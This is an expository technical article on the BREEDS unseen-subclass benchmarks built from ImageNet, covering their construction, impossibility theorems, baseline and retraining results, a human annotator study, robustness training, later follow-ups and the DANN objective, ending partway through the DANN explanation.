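# Domain adaptation to unseen subclasses: the BREEDS benchmarks

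## Background: the problem and how the BREEDS tasks are built

Living-17 is a test in which an image classifier must sort pictures of animals into seventeen groups, including ape, monkey, dog, fox and bear. The groups stay the same between training and testing, but the kinds of animal in each group change. For example, the apes are gibbons and orangutans in the training data, and gorillas and chimpanzees in the test data. Similarly, a classifier that learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese has to label Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs.

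*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds four domain adaptation tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Domain adaptation is the study of how well models perform on data distributed differently from their training data, and how to reduce any loss in performance. Many of its standard examples change the style of the images, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. BREEDS keeps the style the same and changes the subclasses under each label between training and testing. This matters in practice because no training set includes every kind of thing its labels cover. A self-driving car, for instance, will eventually drive in weather that its training images lacked.

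The classifier predicts a *superclass*, such as "ape", which groups several of ImageNet's original classes. Each of those original classes, such as "gibbon", is a *subclass*. The classifier is trained on labeled *source* data and tested on *target* data, which has a different distribution. In Living-17, the source and target share all seventeen superclasses but no subclasses, which makes this an *unseen-subclass shift*. *Target accuracy* is the share of target test images that the classifier assigns to the right superclass.

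*Standard training* minimizes the average loss on the labeled source images and does nothing else. Given *n* source images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the classifier *f* with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is large when *f* gives the true label a low probability. The literature also calls this empirical risk minimization (ERM) or source-only training. Nothing in the sum concerns gorillas.

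A modern classifier has two parts. The *encoder* turns an image into a long list of numbers, its feature vector. The *last layer* is a linear classifier with one set of weights per superclass. It uses these weights to compute a score for each superclass from the feature vector, and predicts the superclass with the highest score. Errors on gorillas can therefore have two causes, which need different remedies. The encoder may map gorillas to a region of feature space where they are mixed with bears. Or the encoder may separate gorillas from everything else, but the last layer, fitted to gibbons and orangutans, has a boundary that puts gorillas on the wrong side.

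### The rules of unsupervised domain adaptation

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner receives unlabeled target images in addition to the labeled source images used in standard training, and it must return a classifier with low error on the target. On Living-17, the unlabeled images include gorillas, chimpanzees, papillons, polar bears and boa constrictors.

Target labels are off limits for hyperparameter tuning as well as training. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of adaptation methods that includes all four BREEDS tasks, uses the term "unsupervised contract" and criticizes many methods for violating it by tuning hyperparameters on target performance. These hyperparameters include the learning rate, the strength of each loss term and when to stop training. Choosing them by accuracy on labeled source data (*selection on source*) keeps to the contract,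 while choosing them by target accuracy (*selection on target*) uses labels that a real user would not have and overstates the method's performance.

An "unseen" subclass may be absent from training or present only without labels. In the original experiments on standard training, the model trained only on source images and had never seen a gorilla. An adaptation method may train on hundreds of gorilla pictures, but without labels identifying them as apes. That is a different and potentially easier problem, because the unlabeled pictures may contain evidence that gorillas belong with orangutans rather than bears. Domain generalization, a neighboring field, is stricter because the learner gets no images from the test domain, though it has labeled data from several other domains.

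### Problems that look similar

The name "subpopulation shift", which Santurkar and colleagues chose for their benchmarks, more often means something else. In its usual sense, which *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still follows, subgroups change their proportions between training and test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put both cases into one formula by writing source and target as mixtures of the same groups *g*:

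$$P_{\text{source}}=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad P_{\text{target}}=\sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

Suppose that 95% of the training apes were orangutans and 5% gibbons, and that the test had equal numbers of both. All the $\alpha_g$ are positive, so the learner has some labeled gibbons and can either count each one more heavily or minimize the loss on the worst-performing group. In Living-17, $\alpha_g$ is zero for gorillas, so the learner has no labeled gorillas to count more heavily and cannot compute its loss on them. Yang and colleagues call this case "attribute generalization", and it is the only one of their four types of shift to which they assign Living-17.

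Their scheme also treats an image as a set of core features, which determine the label, plus attributes that vary freely. On this view, a robust classifier learns the core features and ignores the attributes. This works well for a cow on a beach but less well for a gorilla, because the traits that make an animal a gorilla are not separate from the animal in the way a background is. A BREEDS task tests whether gibbons, orangutans and gorillas share core visual features that marmosets lack, and whether a classifier trained on gibbons and orangutans can learn them.

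A change of style affects how pictures depict the objects in each class, but not which objects belong to the class. DomainNet, for example, is a benchmark with photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches of the same kinds of objects.

In zero-shot learning, the model must name classes that were absent from training, usually with the help of a description or a numerical embedding of the class name. In a zero-shot test on these animals, the correct answer for a gorilla would be "gorilla". In Living-17, "gorilla" is never an answer, so a classifier is not penalized for failing to tell gorillas from chimpanzees.

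Another reason Santurkar and colleagues took both source and target from one existing dataset is that new data bring unintended differences in how people collect the pictures or check the labels. These differences can make a test harder or easier without anyone noticing. Because both source and target come from ImageNet, the subclasses should be nearly all that differs between them.

### Why the usual guarantees do not apply

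Much of the theory of domain adaptation starts from the *covariate shift* assumption. The distribution of inputs may change between source and target, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Under that assumption there is an exact correction, which rewrites the error on the target as a weighted error on the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(f(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

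Let $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ be the densities of an input $x$ in the source and target domains. A learner can estimate the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ from unlabeled images alone, weight each source example by it, and train as usual.

The identity holds only if $p_s(x)$ is positive wherever $p_t(x)$ is, so the source must contain at least a few examples of everything in the target. Garg and colleagues note that the principled methods for covariate shift have strong guarantees when the target's support (the set of inputs that can occur) is a subset of the source's. The same is true of methods that assume *label shift*, where the class proportions change but the distribution of images within each class does not.

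BREEDS violates both conditions by design. Gorillas appear only in the target domain, so a gorilla photograph would have infinite weight, and gibbons appear only in the source, so every gibbon photograph has zero weight. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) calls importance weighting useless when the supports do not overlap. The label shift assumption is the reverse of what happens in BREEDS, where the proportion of apes stays the same but the ape photographs all change.

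The covariate shift assumption holds trivially, because a gorilla picture never occurs in the source and so has no source label for its target label to contradict. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) makes the same complaint about a classic pair of digit datasets, SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwriting). No image belongs to both, which leaves covariate shift "often meaningless". Even where the assumption is not trivial, it cannot be verified statistically, according to *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023).

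*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that adaptation can fail even when covariate shift holds and the two domains are close. Its basic example uses points between 0 and 1, spaced by a small step ξ. The source consists of the odd multiples ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on, all with label 0. The target consists of the even multiples 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on, all with label 1. The permitted classifiers are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right of it. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains. The theory measures distance by comparing how much probability the two domains put on any given interval, and by this measure they are only ξ apart. Each domain has a perfect threshold of its own, but the best threshold for the source is wrong on at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the target.

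A learner that also uses the unlabeled target points can do no better. With the points kept where they are, consider two possible targets, one where every even point has label 1 and one where every even point has label 0. In both cases the learner gets the same labeled odd points and unlabeled even points. Whatever classifier it returns, its errors under the two labelings add up to exactly 1, so its error is at least one half under at least one of them. Therefore, for any learner and any sample size, some labeling gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

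In Living-17, for example, the learner has gibbons labeled as apes, marmosets labeled as monkeys, and unlabeled gorillas. Nothing in the problem setup rules out gorillas being monkeys. People find that absurd because they already know what apes are like, and a learner needs some equivalent source of knowledge.

The paper also identifies what would be enough. An earlier result by Ben-David and others bounds the gap between any classifier's source error and its target error by the sum of two quantities:

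- the distance *d* between the unlabeled source and target, as the permitted classifiers can measure it;
- λ, the lowest combined error on source and target that any single permitted classifier achieves.

If both λ and the distance between the domains are small, even standard training succeeds. The impossibility theorems show that neither condition can be dropped, and that covariate shift cannot replace either one. For BREEDS, λ is probably small if the classifiers are large neural networks, because a network that had labels for all four kinds of ape could presumably learn all four. But the distance is large, because a network that flexible can also tell gorillas from gibbons, and domains that a classifier can easily distinguish are far apart by this measure.

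The paper also gives two examples showing that reweighting can either help or hurt. Both have the same labeled source data, spread evenly over the line, and the same unlabeled target data, confined to a short stretch at the right-hand end. In the first, the target labels agree with the source labels on that stretch, and the reweighted learner is almost perfect while standard training gets everything wrong. In the second, the target labels are the opposite and the results are reversed. The learner cannot tell which example it is in, because it receives the same data in both. The second example violates the covariate shift assumption, but the odd-and-even trick fixes this.

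These are worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines; the theorems imply only that its success depends on some relation between the two domains that the formal assumptions leave out. They add that overlapping supports are not enough, because one could give every missing point a tiny probability, so that the supports coincide, and the examples would behave as before. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the domain gets larger. They also showed that in some settings most of those samples can be unlabeled target data, so such data provably help.

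On the BREEDS benchmarks, any method that benefits from unlabeled images of new subclasses, such as gorillas, relies on a further assumption about how those subclasses relate to the old ones. This assumption is rarely stated, and may be built into the loss, the network or the data augmentation.

### From WordNet to a usable hierarchy

Building the tasks requires a list of which classes belong together. ImageNet's classes are entries in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so "gibbon" sits under "ape", which is several steps below "animal". Santurkar and colleagues used the standard subset of a thousand ImageNet classes and found that WordNet's groups were not suitable without changes.

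WordNet's hierarchy is hard to use for image classification because it groups concepts by meaning, not appearance. "Umbrella" and "roof" both fall under "covering", though they look nothing alike. The hierarchy is also far more detailed in some places than in others. The part below "dog" is 25 times larger than the part below "cat", so a category's distance from the top is a poor guide to how specific it is. An entry can also have several parents, which would give one image two correct labels. When Huh and others clustered WordNet automatically in an earlier attempt, their groups had these problems. They included both "organism", which covered the whole animal kingdom, and the much narrower "produce", while "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common.

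So Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand. They wanted groups whose members look alike, and they wanted categories of similar breadth to sit at the same depth. Four operations sufficed:

- *Collapse a node*: remove it and attach its children directly to its parents. This gets rid of redundant or overly fine levels.
- *Insert a node above*: add a dummy parent, which pushes a category one level further down.
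- *Delete a node*: remove it together with its links. Abstract entries such as "covering" went this way.
- *Add an edge*: attach an entry to a parent, mostly to find a new home for the children of deleted nodes.

In the finished hierarchy, "dog" is at the same level as "cat" and "flower", and every node has exactly one parent. The authors left out the ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Building the hierarchy required judgment, and other editors would have produced a somewhat different one.

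### The four tasks

The steps after the editing are automatic, and the conference version of *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) gives them as pseudocode. The user picks a starting node, a depth and a number of subclasses per superclass. Every node at that depth with enough ImageNet classes beneath it becomes a superclass. The program draws the chosen number of subclasses at random from each superclass, assigns half to the source and half to the target, and relabels their images with the superclass. The tasks keep ImageNet's split into training and test images.

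| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Of these, in source / target | ImageNet classes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 13 | 20 | 10 / 10 | 260 |
| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 30 | 8 | 4 / 4 | 240 |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 17 | 4 | 2 / 2 | 68 |
| Nonliving-26 | non-living things | 5 | 26 | 4 | 2 / 2 | 104 |

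Labels higher in the class hierarchy are broader, which makes the source and target subclasses less alike but gives the model more subclasses to learn from. In Entity-13, whose labels include "mammal" and "furniture", a model learns "mammal" from ten kinds, including Siamese cats, hippopotamuses and dugongs, and must then recognize llamas and armadillos as mammals. In Living-17, the source and target subclasses are much more closely related, but the model learns each label from only two subclasses. The number of labels and of training images per label also varies, so Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies across the four tasks.

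Living-17 is small in absolute terms. Yang and colleagues count 39,780 training images, 4,420 validation images and 1,700 test images, or 1,300 labeled images for each of the 34 source subclasses and 50 test images for each of the 34 target subclasses. Accuracy for "ape" is therefore measured on 100 test images, so one misclassified image changes it by one percentage point.

Before BREEDS, Hendrycks and Dietterich had built a test of "subtype robustness" by hand, taking the unfamiliar subclasses from parts of ImageNet outside the standard thousand classes. Those classes are no longer publicly available, which is a good reason to build a benchmark from the standard thousand instead.

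### Odd members

Santurkar and colleagues list every task's subclasses in full, and some of the groupings are strange. In Entity-30, the source subclasses of "footwear" are clogs, loafers, running shoes and the maillot, a close-fitting swimsuit. The target subclasses are sandals, cowboy boots, Christmas stockings and knee pads. "Fruit" is stranger. The model trains on strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and is tested on buckeyes, acorns, "corn" and "ear" (an ear of grain). Entity-30 also has a "vegetable" superclass, and a model that puts corn there makes a mistake that most shoppers would make too, though a botanist might defend calling all four test subclasses fruit.

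Other groups are sound but narrower than their names. "Carnivore" in Entity-30 has three dogs and a ferret in the source and four dogs in the target, so in practice it is a test of dogs. The editing put dogs and cats at the same depth, but the program draws subclasses at random from everything below a node, and most of the classes below "carnivore" are dogs. The same happens to a lesser degree with "mammal" in Entity-13, where three of the ten source subclasses and six of the ten target subclasses are dogs. In Nonliving-26, "ball" includes the punching bag and "timepiece" includes the parking meter. Nonliving-26 also treats "squash", which includes zucchini, as a non-living superclass.

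Some target subclasses are nearly the same as source subclasses. In Nonliving-26, the "digital computer" class has laptops in the source and notebooks in the target. In Entity-13, "corn" is in the source and "ear" is in the target. These overlaps make the test easier, whereas the knee pad makes it harder.

Six of the 120 target subclasses in Entity-30, or 5%, have odd labels (knee pads, Christmas stockings, buckeyes, acorns, corn and ears). A model that misclassified every picture in those six would lose about five points of accuracy, much less than models actually lose on this task. The human annotators whom Santurkar and colleagues recruited also had little trouble with the new subclasses, which suggests that the groupings are sound on the whole. Odd labels can matter much more within a single superclass, so a result for "fruit" alone means very little.

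### Different papers, different splits

The printed lists record one random draw, and anyone can make another. The code is part of a public software package, and the guide to it, the robustness library's *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains the settings: the depth, the starting node, the number of subclasses, whether to balance them, and how to divide them. The division can be random, or the user can ask for "good" and "bad" splits, which put closely or distantly related subclasses on opposite sides and so make the task easier or harder. There are also ready-made functions for the four published tasks, and these too take the type of split as an argument. (A user should not copy the guide's sample code as it stands. It creates a target dataset and then, in the next line, builds the target's data loader from the source dataset, so that the "target accuracy" would be accuracy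 on familiar subclasses.)

Researchers have used this freedom and added their own variations. *RLSbench* combines the change of subclasses with a change to ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of ImageNet's test set, and also varies the label proportions. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) adds two target sets, Living-17-B and Living-17-C, which reuse some of the original target subclasses because ImageNet has no others. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), each task has one test set of familiar subclasses and one of novel subclasses, and both include corrupted images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares its models directly with the accuracies that Santurkar and colleagues published, which is fair only if the split is the same. Two papers that report target accuracy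 on "Living-17" may have tested on different animals, which could be one reason their results differ by a few points.

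## What standard training loses on unseen subclasses

Santurkar and colleagues measured standard training on the published splits, and later work still uses their figures as a baseline. They trained AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the source images of each task. All six networks started from random weights, so the only labeled apes in their training data were gibbons and orangutans. They trained each network until it converged, which took 300 passes over the data on the two Entity tasks and 450 on the other two.

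The results for ResNet-50, in percent with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer on labeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.2 | 79.3 ± 1.0 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 1.2 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 86.0 ± 1.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 88.1 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 76.6 ± 1.7 |

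The network's accuracy drops by 29 to 46 points when the subclasses change. It still does far better than guessing, which would give 5.9% on Living-17, so much of what it learned carries over to new animals. The intervals account for the limited number of test images but not for variation between training runs.

Among the six networks, those with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy, and they tended to keep a larger fraction of their source accuracy on the target. But depth alone made very little difference. The target accuracies of the three ResNets are within two points of each other on every task, and ResNet-34 has the highest on all four.

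Accuracy on the source is fairly even across superclasses, but on the target it drops far more for some superclasses than for others. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that networks may be more sensitive to new subclasses in some superclasses.

### What retraining the last layer separates

To find out how much of the loss comes from the encoder and how much from the last layer, Santurkar and colleagues kept the encoder *h* from standard training and fitted a new last layer to the target's training images, this time with their labels. Given *m* such images $x'_j$ with superclass labels $y'_j$, the new weights *W* minimize

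$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(W h(x'_j),\,y'_j\big).$$

Only the last layer, *W*, changes, so any recovered accuracy must come from information that the feature vectors already contained and the old last layer used incorrectly. The remaining error is due to the features, at least for a linear classifier.

On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy drops 34 points, from 92.4% on the source subclasses to 58.2% on the unseen target subclasses. Retraining the last layer raises target accuracy to 86.0%, so roughly four-fifths of the loss comes from the last layer and the remaining six points or so come from the features. On the other three tasks, the features account for about twelve points each. The last layer's share of the loss is 58% on Entity-13, 69% on Entity-30 and 75% on Nonliving-26.

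This division is approximate because it uses source accuracy as a stand-in for the best accuracy achievable on the target. That is reasonable, since subclasses were assigned to source and target at random, but a network trained entirely on labeled target images is a better comparison. Santurkar and colleagues also trained such networks, which did better than the retrained networks on every task. Features learned from the source subclasses are therefore useful for the new ones, but worse than features learned from the new ones directly.

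The retrained figures are also slightly too high, because Santurkar and colleagues tried thirteen learning rates for the new layer, from 0.01 to 12, and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The bias is probably small. With 1,700 test images and 86% accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points, so picking the highest-scoring of thirteen equally good and independent runs would add about 1.4 points.

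The new layer learned from about 1,300 labeled pictures each of gorillas and chimpanzees, so the 86.0% doesn't show what an adaptation method could reach without labels. An adaptation method could still exceed 86.0%, because it can change the encoder as well. The new layer may also no longer recognize gibbons, because it learned only from target subclasses, and a useful classifier would need to recognize all four apes.

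Successful retraining also leaves open where gorillas lie in feature space, which matters for adaptation methods. They might lie close to gibbons and orangutans, just on the wrong side of a badly placed boundary. Or they might form their own cluster, far from the other apes, that a linear classifier can pick out once it is given the label. The network has learned something like a general notion of an ape only in the first case.

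*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) concludes that the features from standard training may already be good enough, and that the bottleneck is learning a simple, robust predictor on top of them. In its experiments, a last layer trained with labels from both the training and test domains rarely did much worse than a whole network trained with the same labels. The BREEDS results agree only in part, since most of the loss is in the last layer but training the whole network on the target still helps. One likely reason for the difference is that the networks in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* were pretrained on other images, while the BREEDS networks were trained only on the source.

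Yang and colleagues assign Living-17 to a type of shift they call attribute generalization. On this type of shift, they found that the accuracy of the worst-off group did not improve when they balanced the groups during training, or when they used methods that learn features first and then refit the classifier. This is compatible with the BREEDS result, because retraining works on BREEDS when the new layer is trained on labeled images of the unseen subclasses, such as gorillas, and rebalancing the source data cannot supply those images.

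Earlier layers of the network may also hold some of the missing information. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with subpopulation shift, a classifier trained on an earlier layer's features beats one trained on the final features, even when both use only source data. The paper suggests that the final features are too specialized to the training distribution. If the same holds on BREEDS, a classifier on an earlier layer could recover some of the six points on Living-17 that retraining the last layer does not.

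### How people did

If people lost as much accuracy as the networks, the labels might be the cause. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 20 source images from each of two unnamed superclasses. The annotators then sorted 12 new images from the target subclasses into the two groups. As a control, other annotators sorted new images of the source subclasses. The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random, and three people did each task for 15 cents.

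The annotators were only slightly less accurate on the target than on the source. On Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval. The annotators also did better with the edited hierarchy than with groups that Huh and others derived automatically from WordNet.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested their best network, DenseNet-121, on pairs of superclasses, giving it an image from one and checking which of the two it assigned the higher probability. The network beat the annotators by a wide margin on familiar subclasses but did worse than them on new ones.

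High scores are much easier to get on the pairwise task than on the full task. A network that always ranked the right superclass second out of seventeen would have zero accuracy on the full task, but it would be right on 15 out of 16 random pairs, or 94%. Most random pairs are also easy. Of the 136 possible pairs in Living-17, far more are like ape against butterfly than like ape against monkey or dog against wolf. The human results therefore cannot be compared with the 58.2% in the table, and the study did not measure how well people do at the 17-way or 30-way task.

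The annotators also had prior knowledge of animals, which the networks lacked. Santurkar and colleagues designed the task to make people rely on the images alone, but a person can still recognize a gorilla, and know that gorillas and orangutans are related, without being given the word "ape." The study is good evidence that the groupings make sense, but weaker evidence that the source images contain enough information to learn them. The second point matters more for a network starting from random weights.

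### Easier and harder splits

Santurkar and colleagues also tested their networks on the "good" and "bad" splits, which replace the random division of subclasses with an easier or a harder one. For the superclass "mammal", a good split might put some dogs in both the source and the target, while a bad one might put all the dogs in the source and all the hoofed animals in the target.

Source accuracy was about the same for all three kinds of split. Target accuracy varied a great deal and was lowest for the bad splits. But after the last layer was refitted to labeled target data, the networks reached similar target accuracy on all three.

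With a bad split, the original last layer is less accurate at predicting which superclass a distant subclass belongs to. The encoder does not seem to be worse, since its features separate distant subclasses about as well as near ones once labels are available. This fits the idea that these encoders learn visual features general enough for many animals, while the grouping of animals under labels has to come from somewhere else. Two versions of a BREEDS task can therefore differ widely in difficulty even when the labels, the number of subclasses and the network are the same.

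### Robustness training

Several training methods make classifiers less sensitive to small or artificial changes in an image, and Santurkar and colleagues tested whether any of them also helps with new subclasses:

- *Adversarial training* alters each training image by the small change that most increases the loss, and trains on the result. The change has a maximum size ε (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), set to 0.5 or 1.
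- *Erase noise* blanks out a random rectangle in half of the training images, covering between 2% and 33% of the picture.
- *Gaussian noise* adds random noise to every pixel.
- *Stylized training* uses versions of the images repainted in other styles, which disrupts texture but keeps shapes.

These methods can lower source accuracy, so Santurkar and colleagues compare them by *relative accuracy*, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. For ResNet-18 on Living-17 the figures in percent are:

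| Training | Source | Target | Relative accuracy | Target, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 83.4 |
| Erase noise | 93.1 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.4 | 55.8 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 77.3 |
| Stylized | 79.2 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 72.7 |

Relative accuracy can rise without any improvement on the target, because source accuracy has fallen. For ResNet-50 on Entity-30 with ε = 1, relative accuracy goes from 57.3% to 58.9%, but target accuracy goes from 51.2% to 51.0%.

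None of the methods helps much. Erase noise changes target accuracy by −0.7 to +1.4 points across the four tasks and two networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), which is within the margin of error. Adversarial training raises ResNet-50's target accuracy by half a point on Entity-13 and lowers it by more than two points on Living-17. Gaussian noise clearly hurts accuracy, though Santurkar and colleagues did little tuning and expected a better-chosen noise level to match adversarial training.

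*BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift* reports a more encouraging result for adversarial training after the last layer is retrained, and takes this as a sign that the method produces features that transfer better. With ε = 0.5, ResNet-50 improves from 86.0% to 87.2% on Living-17 and from 76.6% to 78.8% on Nonliving-26, and gains about a point on the other two tasks. But ResNet-18, trained the same way, loses 0.4 to 1.8 points on all four. Any benefit depends on the size of the network and is small next to the loss from new subclasses.

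Stylized training was consistently worse, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks, "especially in the presence of subpopulation shift". Texture plausibly matters because fur, scales and feathers are good clues to the kind of animal, and new subclasses often share them with old ones. The retrained figures also support this, since the stylized encoder is more than ten points behind the standard one even with labeled target data.

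The claim that the loss is "especially" large on the target is harder to support. On Entity-13, Entity-30 and Nonliving-26, ResNet-18 loses more percentage points of accuracy on the source than on the target when it trains on stylized images. The target loss is larger only as a proportion of the original accuracy, and less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller fraction of their accuracy anyway. The network also trains on stylized images but is tested on ordinary photographs, so it faces a style shift as well as new subclasses, and some of the loss must come from that shift. The result therefore doesn't show that a network that relied on shape would be worse at extending "ape" to gorillas. Showing that would require a shape-based network that matched the standard one's accuracy on the source.

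### Has the gap closed since 2020?

For networks trained from scratch, it has barely moved. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Three of their five networks, AlexNet and the two ResNets, also appear in the 2020 experiments. The figures for the ResNets compare as follows:

| Task and network | Source, 2020 | Target, 2020 | Source, 2026 | Target, 2026 |
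|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 58.2 | 90.1 | 61.4 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| Nonliving-26, ResNet-18 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 84.1 | 46.5 |
| Nonliving-26, ResNet-50 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 84.0 | 45.3 |

The gap for ResNet-50 on Nonliving-26 is nearly eight points narrower, but about half of that difference comes from lower source accuracy. The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because Su and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead of 450, held back some source images for validation, kept the checkpoint that did best on them, and reported a single run of each network.

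Newer architectures did not improve target accuracy. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022, scored 57.3% on the Living-17 target, about the same as ResNet-50. ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 42.5% on the target and was also the weakest on the source, at 79.8%. Living-17 has about 40,000 training images, which is probably too few for a transformer starting from random weights. Networks pretrained on larger collections are a different case, because they may already have seen the target subclasses.

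On Living-17, the stylized ResNet-18 had a source accuracy of 79.2%, almost the same as the transformer's, and a target accuracy of 44.0%, which was slightly higher. A drop of that size can evidently happen without any interference with texture. On Nonliving-26, stylized training did better than the transformer on the source (71.4% against 63.2%) but no better on the target.

Su and colleagues also tested whether it matters that standard training pools the subclasses. They first trained networks to tell the source subclasses apart, such as gibbons from orangutans, then froze the encoder and fitted a last layer for the superclasses. For ResNet-50, this narrowed the gap only slightly, from 32.4 to 31.6 points on Living-17 and from 38.6 to 38.2 on Nonliving-26.

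Generative classifiers look more promising. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trains a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to produce images of each superclass. It then classifies a picture by choosing the superclass under which the picture is most likely according to the model. If the splits were the same, these classifiers had higher target accuracy on Living-17 and Entity-30 than the ordinary 2020 classifiers with equal source accuracy, with a much larger advantage on Entity-30.

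The variety of the training data had a much larger effect than the choice of network. Su and colleagues trained on one, two, three or four subclasses per superclass in ImageNet-25, a test with 25 broad superclasses, while keeping the number of images per superclass fixed. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose from 26.1% to 35.9%, 44.4% and 45.8%, while accuracy on familiar ones rose from 79.8% to 85.8%. In the full version of the test, the number of subclasses varies widely. "Dog" has 117 training subclasses and keeps 96.0% accuracy on new breeds, while "bear" has two and drops from 88.3% on familiar subclasses to 19.3% on unseen ones. Dogs also have more images, so the full version does not isolate the effect of variety as the controlled experiment does.

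A standard network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the superclass it predicts, is also a poor indicator that it is failing. When Su and colleagues moved a ResNet-50 from familiar to new animals on Living-17, its accuracy fell by 32 points but its average confidence fell by only 9, from 93.4% to 84.4%. When they corrupted familiar images with blur, noise and similar effects until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, confidence fell by 19 points. This is a bad sign for any method that trains on a network's own confident predictions, since many of those predictions will be wrong.

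The features are no better at revealing new subclasses. Su and colleagues measured how far each test image lies from the nearest superclass center in feature space, adjusting for the spread of the features. If distance revealed new subclasses, their images would lie farther out. On Living-17, a random image of a new subclass was farther out than a random image of a familiar one only 46% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Most images of new subclasses lie near the center of some superclass that the network already knows, and the network predicts the wrong superclass for more than two in five of the new images.

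## Feature alignment: making source and target features look the same

Feature alignment tries to correct a network's errors on new subclasses by changing the encoder. It uses the unlabeled target images to train the encoder so that source and target features have the same distribution, in the hope that a last layer fitted to the source will also work on the target.

### The DANN objective

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method, the domain-adversarial neural network or DANN. It adds a *domain classifier* *D* to the network, which reads a feature vector and outputs the probability that the image came from the target. Let *h* be the encoder and *W* the last layer, and suppose there are *n* source images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and *m* unlabeled target images $x'_j$. The objective is

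$$E(h,W,D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(Wh(x_i),y_i\big)-\kappa\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{1-D(h(x_i))}+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{D(h(x'_j))}\right].$$

The part before the minus sign is the standard training loss. The bracket is the domain classifier's loss, which is small when *D* correctly identifies whether each image came from the source or the target, and κ > 0 sets its weight. Training adjusts *D* to minimize the bracket, and adjusts *h* and *W* to minimize *E*. The encoder therefore has to produce features that support accurate predictions on the source but make it hard for *D* to distinguish source from target. If the source and target features have identical distributions, the best *D* can do is output one half every time, and the bracket reaches 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

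One training step on Living-17 goes as follows:

1. The program draws some labeled source images, such as a gibbon marked "ape", and some unlabeled target images, such as a gorilla. The encoder turns each into a feature vector.
2. The last layer predicts a superclass for the source images only, which gives the classification loss $L_y$.
3. The domain classifier predicts the origin of every image, which gives the domain loss $L_d$.
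4. The last layer's weights move in the direction that lowers $L_y$, and the domain classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers $L_d$.
5. The encoder's weights θ move in the direction that lowers $L_y$ and raises $L_d$, with step size η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\kappa\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so ordinary training software can do all the updates in one pass. If the domain classifier has learned that broad dark faces indicate the target, the fifth step changes the encoder so that a gorilla's features carry less of this information, and no step uses the gorilla's label, "ape".

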